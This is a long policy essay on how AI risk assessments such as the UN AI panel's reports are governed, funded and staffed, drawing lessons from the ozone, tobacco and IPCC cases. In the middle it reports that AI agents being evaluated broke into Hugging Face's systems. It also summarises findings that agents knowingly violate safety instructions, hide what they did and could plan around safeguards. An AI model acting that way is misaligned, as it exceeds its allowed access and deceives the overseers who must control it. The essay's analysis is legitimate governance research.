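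The standards body would test products and set standards, so it would not produce assessments in the sense used here, but it could still affect them. Its staff would see unreleased models, which assessors rarely see, and a developer might come to treat a pass from its own industry's body as the final judgment on a risk. Assessors would want the body's results but could not simply adopt them, because the companies being tested would pay for most of the testing.

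Funding is also a weak point at the UN. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks three governments and a private fund for contributions it could not have done its work without. Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, told the General Assembly on 19 June 2026 that in-person meetings were vital and asked delegates to keep paying for them, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

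In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel named its donors but did not disclose the amounts or conditions of their gifts. They say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture. They propose a common pool so that nobody can match one government's gift to a particular output. That seems sensible for any assessment of AI, and donors would lose only some visibility.

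Governments had a similar worry about the secretariat. UN agencies compete for donors and for the right to work on AI, and governments did not want any of them steering the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat. They preferred to draw on all the agencies that work on AI. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. One useful safeguard is that the people who help with drafting come from the United Nations University and answer to the panel on matters of substance. Tucker and colleagues want the panel more clearly separated from the digital office because the office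 has policy aims of its own.

### The argument over a link to governments

According to Oweke, the hardest part of negotiating Resolution 79/325 was deciding how independent the panel should be from governments. Developing countries wanted a limited link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might exert influence. Oweke negotiated for one side, so a European diplomat might describe the talks differently.

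Both sides had a reasonable case. The developing countries were worried about legitimacy and the richer ones about credibility, as Cash and colleagues use those terms. A government that depends on AI systems built elsewhere has reason to want a say in what experts study about them. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, made nearly this point to the General Assembly in June. But any channel for governments to guide the experts is also open to those with large AI companies to protect. The two sides easily agreed to keep the technology companies at a distance.

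The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council would then have a chance to review it. It hoped this would balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel that was created has no such council. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) already contained the panel's more visible features, including two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and a yearly presentation to a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

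The final text set out no procedure for making the UN AI panel's rules. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, the plenary of governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to prepare and approve reports. The UN AI panel has no plenary, and Oweke writes that governments adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on a fuller one. The panel therefore had to write its own rules while writing its first report.

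The co-chairs described the results in June. The members divided into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the content. A smaller editorial group, open to any member, met weekly to take urgent decisions. At the end, each member could read the whole report and either sign off or have a disagreement printed at the back, so no individual could block publication. No member recorded a disagreement. Ressa added that members must keep their declarations of interest up to date and that the panel strictly limits who can see its documents.

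These practices are sensible, but two co-chairs described them in a meeting, and the panel has not published them as rules that outsiders could hold it to. In July Tucker and colleagues were still asking it to publish how it weighs evidence, chooses priorities and makes decisions when members disagree. The omission matters more here than it would at the IPCC, where governments know the rules because they wrote them.

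### Speed against review

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online ones. It had little choice about the date, because its FAQ had promised an inaugural annual report for the first Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. It delivered a "preliminary" report instead and moved the first annual one to 2027. Bengio told the General Assembly that the July report could not be comprehensive and that the panel might later arrange to consult outside experts.

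IPCC reports take six to seven years by Oweke's count, and IPBES assessments about three. Much of that time goes to successive rounds of drafts and comments, which catch errors and make it harder for governments to claim later that they weren't consulted. Pouget and colleagues think the slow process also has political value, because the officials who work through a report later meet in other negotiations.

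AI changes too fast for that timetable. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, task length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. If the trend lasted through a six-year cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold, and the approved summary would describe systems no longer in use. Even a yearly report is rather slow, and at the June briefing the European Union asked what the panel could offer between editions.

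The panel addresses this with thematic briefs, which in July it expected to write on subjects such as the environment and child safety. Then, that summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel made this the subject of its first brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its second brief, in November, covered how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the second brief's main finding, that developing frontier models is only one of several routes. The two briefs serve largely different audiences, and publishing them separately meant that neither audience had to wait for the other's brief.

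Briefs are faster to produce than annual reports but, Oweke notes, receive less scientific scrutiny. The September brief appeared as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be ready while world leaders were in New York. If a brief contained a mistake, companies that disliked the finding could cite the mistake for years, and they would have a fair point about the process. A reasonable compromise would be to publish fast, label the brief as provisional, and have the next annual report confirm or correct each of its findings.

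Fast reports written by experts can also be politically cautious. Critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach a compromise among governments. Ressa said that reaching agreement among 40 scientists, with no governments involved, similarly pulled their report towards the centre, so that it shows "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

### One report or two

In July 2024, before the UN had made any decisions, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on these tradeoffs. Pouget and colleagues drew on it to argue that no single report could both win political acceptance and keep up with the most advanced systems. To be politically accepted, a report must involve many countries and cover many subjects, since much of the world cares more about gaining from AI than about its most extreme risks.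 This makes the report slow to produce. Keeping up with the most advanced systems requires a small expert team that can use evidence from outside peer-reviewed journals, some of which only companies hold. Governments would find it hard to supervise such a team without slowing it down.

They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one on a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly one only on the risks of advanced AI, building on the UK's report but with a permanent host. They compared three candidates. The network of government AI safety institutes had the closest contact with the technology but included few countries. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, had the best record of producing yearly expert reports, though China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. The International Science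 Council, a federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent but depended on project funding. The two reports would keep formal links, perhaps through a signed memorandum, without either having to wait for the other.

AI now has two fast reports led by experts, but it lacks a slower one that governments have worked through together, as Pouget and colleagues had in mind. The UK-backed report continued, and its second edition came out in February 2026. The UN chose yearly reports by independent experts, which is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues had warned it against. Governments have less of a role in producing these reports than they do at the UN's radiation committee, where they commission reports and review drafts.

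The paper predicted that a scientist-led UN process would dilute discussion of AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The first prediction looks doubtful so far. The September brief dealt directly with loss of control, and Tucker and colleagues complain that the July report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence compared with the harms of existing systems. It is too early to judge the second. Delegates praised the panel warmly in June, but they had not yet read any of its report.

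Coordination between the two assessments has come through the people involved rather than a memorandum. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the report on the evidence dilemma. This overlap probably saves effort, but when the two agree, a sceptical company or government can reply that it has heard from the same scientist twice.

Pouget and colleagues seem to have been right about the problem, but only half of their solution has been tried. Developing countries were asking for the other half when they wanted a link to governments. Pouget and colleagues also conceded that if only one process were possible, it should probably be a UN-led scientific report. Governments may have reasoned the same way, since nobody could be sure in 2025 that the UK would keep supporting the other process.

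### How the wording decides whether an answer is possible

The September brief shows how much an assessment depends on its question. If a government had asked the panel "Are AI agents safe?" after the break-in at Hugging Face, the panel could not have answered. The question sets no threshold for "safe", so OpenAI and a regulator could each apply their own, and "AI agents" includes future agents that nobody has built.

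The panel asked the narrower question of what this incident showed about loss of control, which it defined as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or shutting down an AI system that acts on its own. It could answer this question using three conditions that researchers had long said could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment lets it do so. The panel found all three in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable.

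A third wording, "What would change this estimate?", would be more useful still to readers who disagree. The panel did not put its findings in this form, but they are easy to convert. One of its main concerns is that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. An estimate of the risk should therefore fall if agents trained by a new method stopped doing this in tests they could not recognise as tests, and rise if they kept doing it after developers had tried to train it out of them. The estimate should also depend on whether safeguards still work against agents that understand them and can plan around them. A developer who thinks the risk is small and an official who thinks it is large could both endorse this list today, because neither would have to change their mind about the risk.

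DuPont's 1975 promise included no such list of observations, which is partly why it went untested for thirteen years. But a company that wants to delay can always ask for one more observation, as the tobacco industry did. The commissioning body should therefore have the experts fix the list before the results come in, and set a date for them to revisit it.

### Signs that a mandate is failing

The most worrying sign is that some governments keep asking the panel for recommendations, which its mandate forbids. At the June briefing, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, asked what the panel would recommend on access to technology, financing and technology transfer. Brazil also expected recommendations. Bengio explained that the panel makes none because doing so would quickly politicise it. India, by contrast, urged the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and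 to give opportunities as much attention as risks. If the main readers want advice and receive only evidence, they may stop reading, as the parties to the biodiversity convention did with the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The November brief on building AI capacity looks like a good response, since it addresses much of what developing countries asked about without telling them what to do.

Another sign is that nobody can say how the experts chose their subjects. Tucker and colleagues point out that the emphases of the July report match the research interests of some of its best-known experts. This may be innocent, since governments presumably wanted those people because they work on important problems. But without a published method, readers cannot tell whether the emphases reflect considered priorities or personal interests.

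Changes to the publication schedule can also be an early warning. A four-month-old panel can easily be excused for postponing one annual report. It would be more serious if the 2027 edition were also shortened to fit the date of a diplomatic meeting, or if briefs began to replace the reviewed report they were meant to supplement.

The least visible way for an assessment to fail is for its mandate to expire. The UK initially commissioned its report for one year, and by August 2024 Pouget and colleagues were urging that it continue until something permanent could replace it. A host that loses interest in such a report, or dislikes a finding, can let the mandate lapse without publicly rejecting anything.

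## Choosing the authors and deciding the part of company scientists

Choosing authors for an AI assessment is awkward because many of the people who know most about the risks work for the companies whose products they would be judging. The three AI bodies give company staff different roles. The Singapore Consensus has them among its contributors, the UN AI panel has a few as members, and the International AI Safety Report lets companies comment on drafts but not write them. Older cases from ozone and tobacco help to show when each arrangement is safe.

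### Contributors, members and reviewers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) credits more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Ten of them work for large technology companies: two at Anthropic and one each at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The contributors also include staff of the British, South Korean and Japanese AI institutes and the EU's AI Office. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has one of the 14 seats on the steering committee.

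Company staff did not control the text. None of the seven people who coordinated the writing works for a developer, and all contributors speak only for themselves. The text is fairly blunt, though nobody can know whether it would have been blunter without company staff. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives and face more accountability.

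The subject probably made agreement easier, because a company gives up little by agreeing that the world needs better tests for AI agents. Casper and Mindermann argue that a shared research agenda serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". The academic and nonprofit contributors may have the most at stake, because the document is meant to inform research funding and many of them do the research it recommends. That is also a conflict of interest, though a milder one than that of a company selling the product.

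The UN AI panel gives company staff a stronger position because its members write and approve the report. Oweke pointed out for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American technology companies. They are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. At least seven others founded companies or help run them, according to the biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that builds its own AI models, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before moving to a Chinese research laboratory. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

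If company staff are included for their inside knowledge of frontier models, the panel gets rather little of it. Barral leads work on AI research and healthcare, and Tadesse runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Nickel's is the only one of the four biographies that mentions research on the alignment of frontier AI. When the panel wrote its September brief about OpenAI's agents, it had no member from OpenAI, but it had members from two of OpenAI's competitors and from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's large shareholders.

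According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, these members formally serve in a personal capacity and, as UN "experts on mission", have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise bars them from taking orders from their employers, but those employers still pay their salaries, and Oweke notes that critics have accused some of these firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

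The International AI Safety Report gives companies the smallest role in producing the text. None of its more than 30 writers lists a frontier developer as an employer, and most work at universities or research nonprofits. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to specialists, then a combined draft to the government nominees, senior academic advisers, the 18 industry reviewers and about 30 civil society organisations. These labels are loose, since the civil society reviewers include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

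Writers who don't work for AI companies can still have ties to them. Charlotte Stix, a member of the writing group, works at Apollo Research, which needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. This tie is much weaker than a salary, but it gives Apollo some reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Limiting company scientists to review also has a drawback, because reviewers respond to what the writers have already thought of. A company scientist who knows that a popular test is misleading can say so in a comment, but the writers may be unable to check the claim, and the scientist, unlike an author, has no responsibility for helping to find a better test.

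### What industry engineers found under the ozone treaty

The best argument for including company staff as authors comes from the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The treaty requires governments to review its limits at least every four years using expert assessments. Atmospheric scientists could tell governments how much ozone was disappearing, but governments also needed to know how fast each industry could stop using CFCs and halons, a related group of gases used to put out fires.

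From 1989, committees of experts took on that question, one for each main sector, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire protection. Many members were engineers at companies that used the chemicals. Others came from chemical producers, governments and universities. Each committee went through its sector use by use, asking what the chemical did, what could replace it and when the replacement would be ready. In their first assessment, in 1989, the experts concluded that industry could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The treaty then required a cut of only half.

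Halons seemed the hardest case, since fire engineers had long regarded them as irreplaceable in places such as aircraft and computer rooms. But the fire specialists knew that much of the gas escaped in tests, training and leaks, and that comparatively little was used on fires. Companies could stop most of those releases without losing any fire protection. They could also recover the halon in existing cylinders and save it for the few uses that had no substitute. Developed countries stopped producing halons at the start of 1994, two years before they stopped producing CFCs.

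Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that outsiders would have missed many of these cuts. The engineers who ran a process knew how it worked, and until then they had little reason to explain it to a regulator. On a committee, someone who called a cut impossible had to say so in front of peers from other firms, some of whom might already have made it. Members also took ideas back to their firms and tried them, so to some extent the committees created the options they reported on, which a group of professors could hardly have done.

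Parson's argument is convincing for those committees, but it depends on the treaty. Governments had already decided that the use of these chemicals would fall, so a company gained more from learning to do without them than from insisting that it couldn't. The engineers also neglected some alternatives. In 1993 Foron, a struggling manufacturer in eastern Germany, began selling refrigerators cooled with hydrocarbons. Greenpeace had promoted the idea, and most of the industry had dismissed it as a fire hazard. Established companies knew a great deal about their own technology and had less reason to investigate a cheap gas that nobody could patent.

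### Methyl bromide

The same panel had much more trouble with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, except for quarantine treatments and "critical" uses. A use was critical if it had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market.

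Growers applied to their own governments, which passed the requests on. A technical committee reviewed each request and made a recommendation, and the treaty's members decided. The committee included people from farming and fumigation and researchers who worked on alternatives. From its early years, it struggled to agree on how quickly use could fall.

In March 2004 governments held a special meeting in Montreal because they had failed to settle the exemptions for 2005, the first year of the supposed phase-out. They allowed the United States to use about 35% of the amount it had consumed in 1991. That exceeded its 2004 limit of 30% on production and imports, although the difference had to come from existing stocks. American strawberry growers continued to receive shrinking exemptions until 2016. The sociologist Brian Gareau argues in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) that the treaty had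 come to protect the market position of growers, especially in California.

The committee does not deserve all the blame for this. It sometimes recommended less than governments had asked for, and the United States pressed its case as a matter of policy. But the committee was in a weak position because much of the evidence about yields and costs came from the applicants. Soil, climate and pests vary from one valley to the next, so a grower could always reply that an alternative that worked in Spain would not work in California. Electronics engineers could not make this argument so easily, because circuit boards vary less from place to place.

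### The Tobacco Working Group

In 1968 the US National Cancer Institute set up a group, later known as the Tobacco Working Group, to help develop a "less hazardous" cigarette. The institute reasoned that millions of people would keep smoking whatever doctors told them, so a cigarette that caused less cancer could save many lives. It invited senior scientists from the cigarette companies because they knew how to design and make cigarettes and its own staff did not.

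The group had experimental cigarettes made with different tobaccos, papers and additives. Researchers collected the tar from the smoke, painted it on the skin of mice and counted the tumours. This could show whether one tar was more carcinogenic than another in mice, but not how people would smoke the new cigarettes. Smokers who want a certain dose of nicotine tend to draw harder on weaker cigarettes, cover the ventilation holes or smoke more cigarettes, so they can take in far more tar than a machine test measures.

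Mark Parascandola, an epidemiologist at the institute, studied the group using company documents made public through litigation. In *Science, Industry, and Tobacco Harm Reduction* (2005), he describes company scientists who officially sat as individuals while their companies' executives and lawyers closely watched what they did. The companies had a strong interest in the programme's basic assumption, that a different kind of cigarette might be the answer to the harm from smoking, and much less interest in research on addiction.

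In 1978 Gio Gori, who ran the programme, co-wrote an article suggesting that people might smoke limited numbers of some low-tar cigarettes at a "tolerable" risk. Health officials quickly distanced themselves from it. In 2001 the institute reviewed the evidence and found no sign that half a century of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Many independent researchers had also believed in low-tar cigarettes, so the company scientists are not solely responsible for this. But their presence seems to have made it easier for a government programme to spend a decade on a question that suited the industry.

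Serving in a "personal capacity" did little to keep the cigarette scientists independent of the companies. The UN's explicit ban on taking instructions is stronger than anything they appear to have signed. But outsiders learned how closely the companies had supervised them only because courts forced the release of the documents decades later.

### Feasibility, harm and divided interests

There is a good case for having company scientists help answer questions about technical feasibility but not questions about harm. A company's engineers usually know more than anyone else about what its factories can do, but the company rarely gains from a finding that its product hurts people. In *Rethinking the science-policy interface for chemicals, waste, and pollution*, Allan, Borthakur and colleagues make the second point about a UN chemicals panel that governments were then negotiating. They object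 to treating industry as just another stakeholder, because chemical companies produce much of the knowledge about chemicals, keep a lot of it confidential, and may focus their research on benefits rather than on uncertain long-term risks. People affected by pollution have far less money to commission their own research.

But the methyl bromide committee was judging feasibility too. It belonged to the same panel as the solvents and halon committees and did broadly similar work. The clearest difference was who gained from a finding that users could stop. Electronics companies wanted to be free of a solvent that was about to become scarce and expensive, and companies that sold substitutes wanted customers. Strawberry growers competed with one another, but nearly all wanted to keep using methyl bromide. Each applicant was also seeking its own exemption, so nobody lost business by supporting a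 neighbour's claim.

A company scientist can be useful even on a question of harm when companies' interests are divided. DuPont's McFarland helped the Ozone Trends Panel measure ozone loss, and the result strengthened the case against CFCs. DuPont stood to gain more from substitutes than some of its competitors did. McFarland was also the panel's only industry member, and the panel was reanalysing measurements that CFC makers did not control. The cigarette companies' interests were not divided in this way, and the companies knew more about how people smoked than the officials they were advising.

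The tobacco case also shows that a question about harm can look like one about engineering. Answering "Can we make a less hazardous cigarette?" requires a judgement about what counts as less hazardous, as well as knowledge of cigarette design, and the designers' employers had a strong interest in that judgement. "Can developers make this model safe enough to release?" raises the same problem. A commissioning body would do better to split that question. Company engineers could help to say which safeguards they can build, how soon and at what cost, while people without a stake in the answer judge how much risk would remain.

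For AI, the closest equivalent of the ozone committees is probably the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, on managing the risks of AI agents. It sets out ten principles, including least privilege (an agent should have only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (people must be able to stop it), and describes how developers put them into practice. The companies have a commercial reason to help, since Casper and Mindermann report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back sales of agents. But the report has no deadline. The ozone engineers had to say how much industry could cut and by when, because governments were about to write the answer into a treaty. Without something similar, an engineer who wrongly says a safeguard is impractical faces no consequences.

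The ozone case also suggests looking beyond the developers for authors. Many of the most useful participants worked for companies that bought CFCs and had no particular loyalty to the product. Banks, hospitals and software companies that use AI agents are in a similar position. They bear some of the losses when an agent goes wrong, see failures that the developer may not, and would mostly be happy to switch to a safer supplier.

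Frontier developers disagree on some questions. Companies that publish their models' weights (the files needed to run or modify a model) have an interest in playing down the risks of doing so, while companies that keep their weights private have an interest in exaggerating them. An assessment of open-weight models would be worse with authors from only one side than with authors from neither, but if both sides take part, each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. However, all of these companies stand to lose billions of dollars if training ever more capable models is found to be dangerous in itself, so company authors would be a poor choice for assessing that question, however honest they were.

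### Nomination and balance

The UN held an open call in autumn 2025 for seats on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the panel, the UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly. At the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected scientific bureau selects the authors. An open call lets in people whose governments would never have nominated them. The IPCC's method gives governments a part in choosing the authors, which can help when those governments later have to approve the text.

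The International AI Safety Report separates the two aims. Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members include university professors and Canada's chief science adviser, and a different group writes the report. According to the UK government, the nominees also share and promote the findings in their own countries. This gives governments a part in the work without giving them control of the text, and it is probably the easiest of these ideas for another assessment to copy.

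The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for balance by geography and gender and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. But the resolution doesn't limit the total number of members from industry, so in principle 20 companies could have supplied all 40 members. The nationality limit also does little to limit how many members work for one country's companies. The panel's two American members are both professors, and the four members who work for American companies are nationals of France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy.

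The General Assembly approved the balanced list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Because the United States objected to the panel's existence, choosing different experts would probably not have changed its vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Neznamov, whose position at a state-owned bank it described as a potential conflict of interest. Governments voted on the whole list, so they could not reject just one person.

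The mix of disciplines among authors gets less attention than the mix of countries, but it can affect the findings more. Most of the UN panel's members are computer scientists or work in closely related fields. The exceptions include a philosopher, a journalist and a specialist in children's rights, and none of the published biographies mentions a legal career. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticizes the September brief for treating the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a failure of the model's alignment. The paper treats it as a failure of corporate oversight, for which the law already has remedies.

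This seems partly fair. The panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and it described AI safety as a matter of corporate governance as well as collective security. But it reserved its gravest language for how developers train agents. A panel with more lawyers and accident investigators might have reversed that emphasis. That would not necessarily have been more accurate, but readers would have had more confidence that somebody had argued for it.

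For a contested risk, an author team also needs people who disagree about the risk. The 2026 International AI Safety Report does this reasonably well. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could escape human control, and Narayanan, who thinks estimates of that kind of catastrophe mean little. A company that dislikes a finding will look for a sceptic to say the authors ignored, but that complaint is harder to make when a prominent sceptic has read the draft.

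### The small pool of independent experts

A strict rule against company ties would exclude a large share of the field. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many who stayed in universities rely on companies for grants, computing power or part-time jobs. Savarese, for example, is both a Stanford professor and chief scientist at Salesforce.

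Geography makes the shortage worse. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess them. A panel drawn from 37 countries will therefore include many people who know how AI affects health or farming and few who have worked on a frontier model. Those countries need that knowledge of AI's effects, but the panel has to get expertise in frontier models from somewhere else.

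The shortage shows in how often the same names recur. Bengio, who leads or co-leads the other two bodies, also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang advised on the report and sat on the Consensus's steering committee. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the report and belong to the UN panel. These people are well qualified, but a mistake that many of them share could appear in all three bodies' reports.

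Several approaches could widen the pool, but each has drawbacks. Former employees of developers know how the companies work, although some may still own shares or have signed confidentiality agreements. Government AI institutes test unreleased models and pay their own staff, but they need developers' cooperation, and their governments may want the industry to succeed. Training more experts in countries without frontier companies would help most in the long run, but it would take too long to help with the next edition.

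Another possibility is to use company scientists as witnesses. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, which assesses whether substances cause cancer, uses the term "invited specialists" for people who have knowledge its assessors need but also a conflict of interest. They may attend and answer questions, but they do not draft the text on the cancer evidence or take part in the final evaluation. This would suit AI well because authors could question the people who ran a test instead of guessing from a system card. The authors would then write their conclusions without the company scientists taking part.

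When companies supply authors, their number and position matter. In 2014 critics objected that scientists from the insecticide makers Bayer and Syngenta were lead authors of an IPBES assessment of pollinators. The report was two years from publication, so critics could not yet point to bias in the text. Allan and colleagues suggest writing in teams to avoid the accusation that industry "authored" a report. A team helps only if the other members know enough to challenge the company scientist, and the pool of people who do is small.

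The table below is a suggested starting point for drawing up an author list. If a report covers several of these questions, different chapters can follow different rows.

| Question | Interests of the companies | Part for company scientists | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What research is needed? | Mostly compatible with the public's | Contributors, with outsiders coordinating the text | Singapore Consensus |
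| Which safeguards can companies adopt, how soon and at what cost? | Divided, because some gain from the change | Authors from several companies, including users of the product | Ozone committees on solvents and halons |
| Which safeguards can companies adopt, how soon and at what cost? | United against the change | Witnesses, with independent authors checking their costs | Methyl bromide exemptions |
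| How likely or severe is the harm? | Divided | A small minority of authors, using data that others can reanalyse | Ozone Trends Panel |
| How likely or severe is the harm? | United in wanting a low estimate | Witnesses and reviewers only | Tobacco Working Group, as a warning |
| What went wrong at one company? | That company wants a mild verdict and its rivals may want a harsh one | The company gives evidence and corrects facts, and neither it nor its rivals supply authors | UN AI panel's September brief, which had members from rivals |

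## Handling conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias someone's judgement of the matter being assessed, whether or not it does. A salary from a developer is the most obvious example, but an author may also own shares, run a laboratory on company grants, or work for a ministry that wants to attract AI companies. Most AI experts have some such tie, so an assessment needs a rule about which ties matter and what people who have them may still do.

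### Evidence that ties matter

In the best-known study, *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Reviews are similar to assessments, since their authors were judging largely the same research. Thirty-one reviews had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 (13%) did. Barnes and Bero had assessors grade the quality of each review without seeing the authors' names. Quality, peer review, topic and year of publication did not explain the difference.

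The study cannot show that tobacco money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the harm. This hardly matters when choosing authors, since a panel full of tobacco-funded scientists would reach the same conclusion whether or not the money had changed their minds. But it does affect the remedy, because if companies mostly pick people who agree with them, those people will probably hold the same views after the payments stop.

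The effect is much smaller in drug trials. In the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh, Bero and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug or medical device studies by who paid for them. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 27% more often than others, and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. They did no worse on standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and did better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. So the bias, if it is one, probably comes from choices that these checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and which results to publish. Companies may also pay for trials they expect to succeed. The data on side effects were too sparse to show a difference.

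The gap was sevenfold among the passive smoking reviews and about a quarter among the trials, possibly because a reviewer has to weigh dozens of conflicting studies, whereas a trial has a protocol and a measured outcome. An assessment of a contested AI risk leaves at least as much to judgement as those reviews did.

For AI, the most useful evidence concerns what researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI, and compared the work of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. The study also found little research on several commercially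 sensitive subjects, including persuasive or addictive features and errors in medical and financial uses.

That finding concerns research priorities and does not show that company researchers slant their results. The comparison is also imperfect because many university researchers receive company money. But the finding points to a problem that no rule about authors can solve. If companies fund most of the research and neglect a subject, even authors with no conflicts of interest will find little research on it to assess.

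### Disclosure

The mildest tool is to have experts declare their ties and let others decide how much to discount what they say. The European Medicines Agency (2024), which evaluates medicines for the EU, publishes each expert's declaration and CV on its website, with a label showing whether the expert has direct interests, indirect interests or none. Experts renew their declarations every year, and the agency has a "breach of trust" procedure for those who leave something out.

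The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC (2019), posts a summary of participants' interests about two months before each meeting, partly so that outsiders can report undeclared ties. These summaries can be specific. For a 2018 meeting on IARC's own rules, *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) recorded that one observer worked for a consulting firm that the American Beverage Association had paid to prepare comments and send her to the meeting.

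The IPCC keeps its conflict-of-interest forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Its committee on conflicts reviewed all 45 forms from its elected leaders in March 2013 and found no conflict, according to IPCC (2018). Some committee members had already worried that the forms contained too little information, and the committee had agreed to ask thirteen senior people for more detail. Outsiders could not check the forms or the verdict. Confidentiality presumably helps the IPCC recruit volunteers, whom it does not pay, but it deprives sceptical readers of most of the benefit of disclosure.

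People also disclose less than they should. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West and colleagues used public records to check whether authors had received funding from, collaborated with or worked for social media companies. About half of the studies in leading journals had such ties, and the published papers did not disclose most of them. Several of those companies also develop AI.

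Even full disclosure can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they inflated their advice even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough. Guessing the value of coins is very different from writing a report, but an assessment that only discloses its authors' ties relies on readers to correct for bias, which people seem to do badly.

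### Recusal

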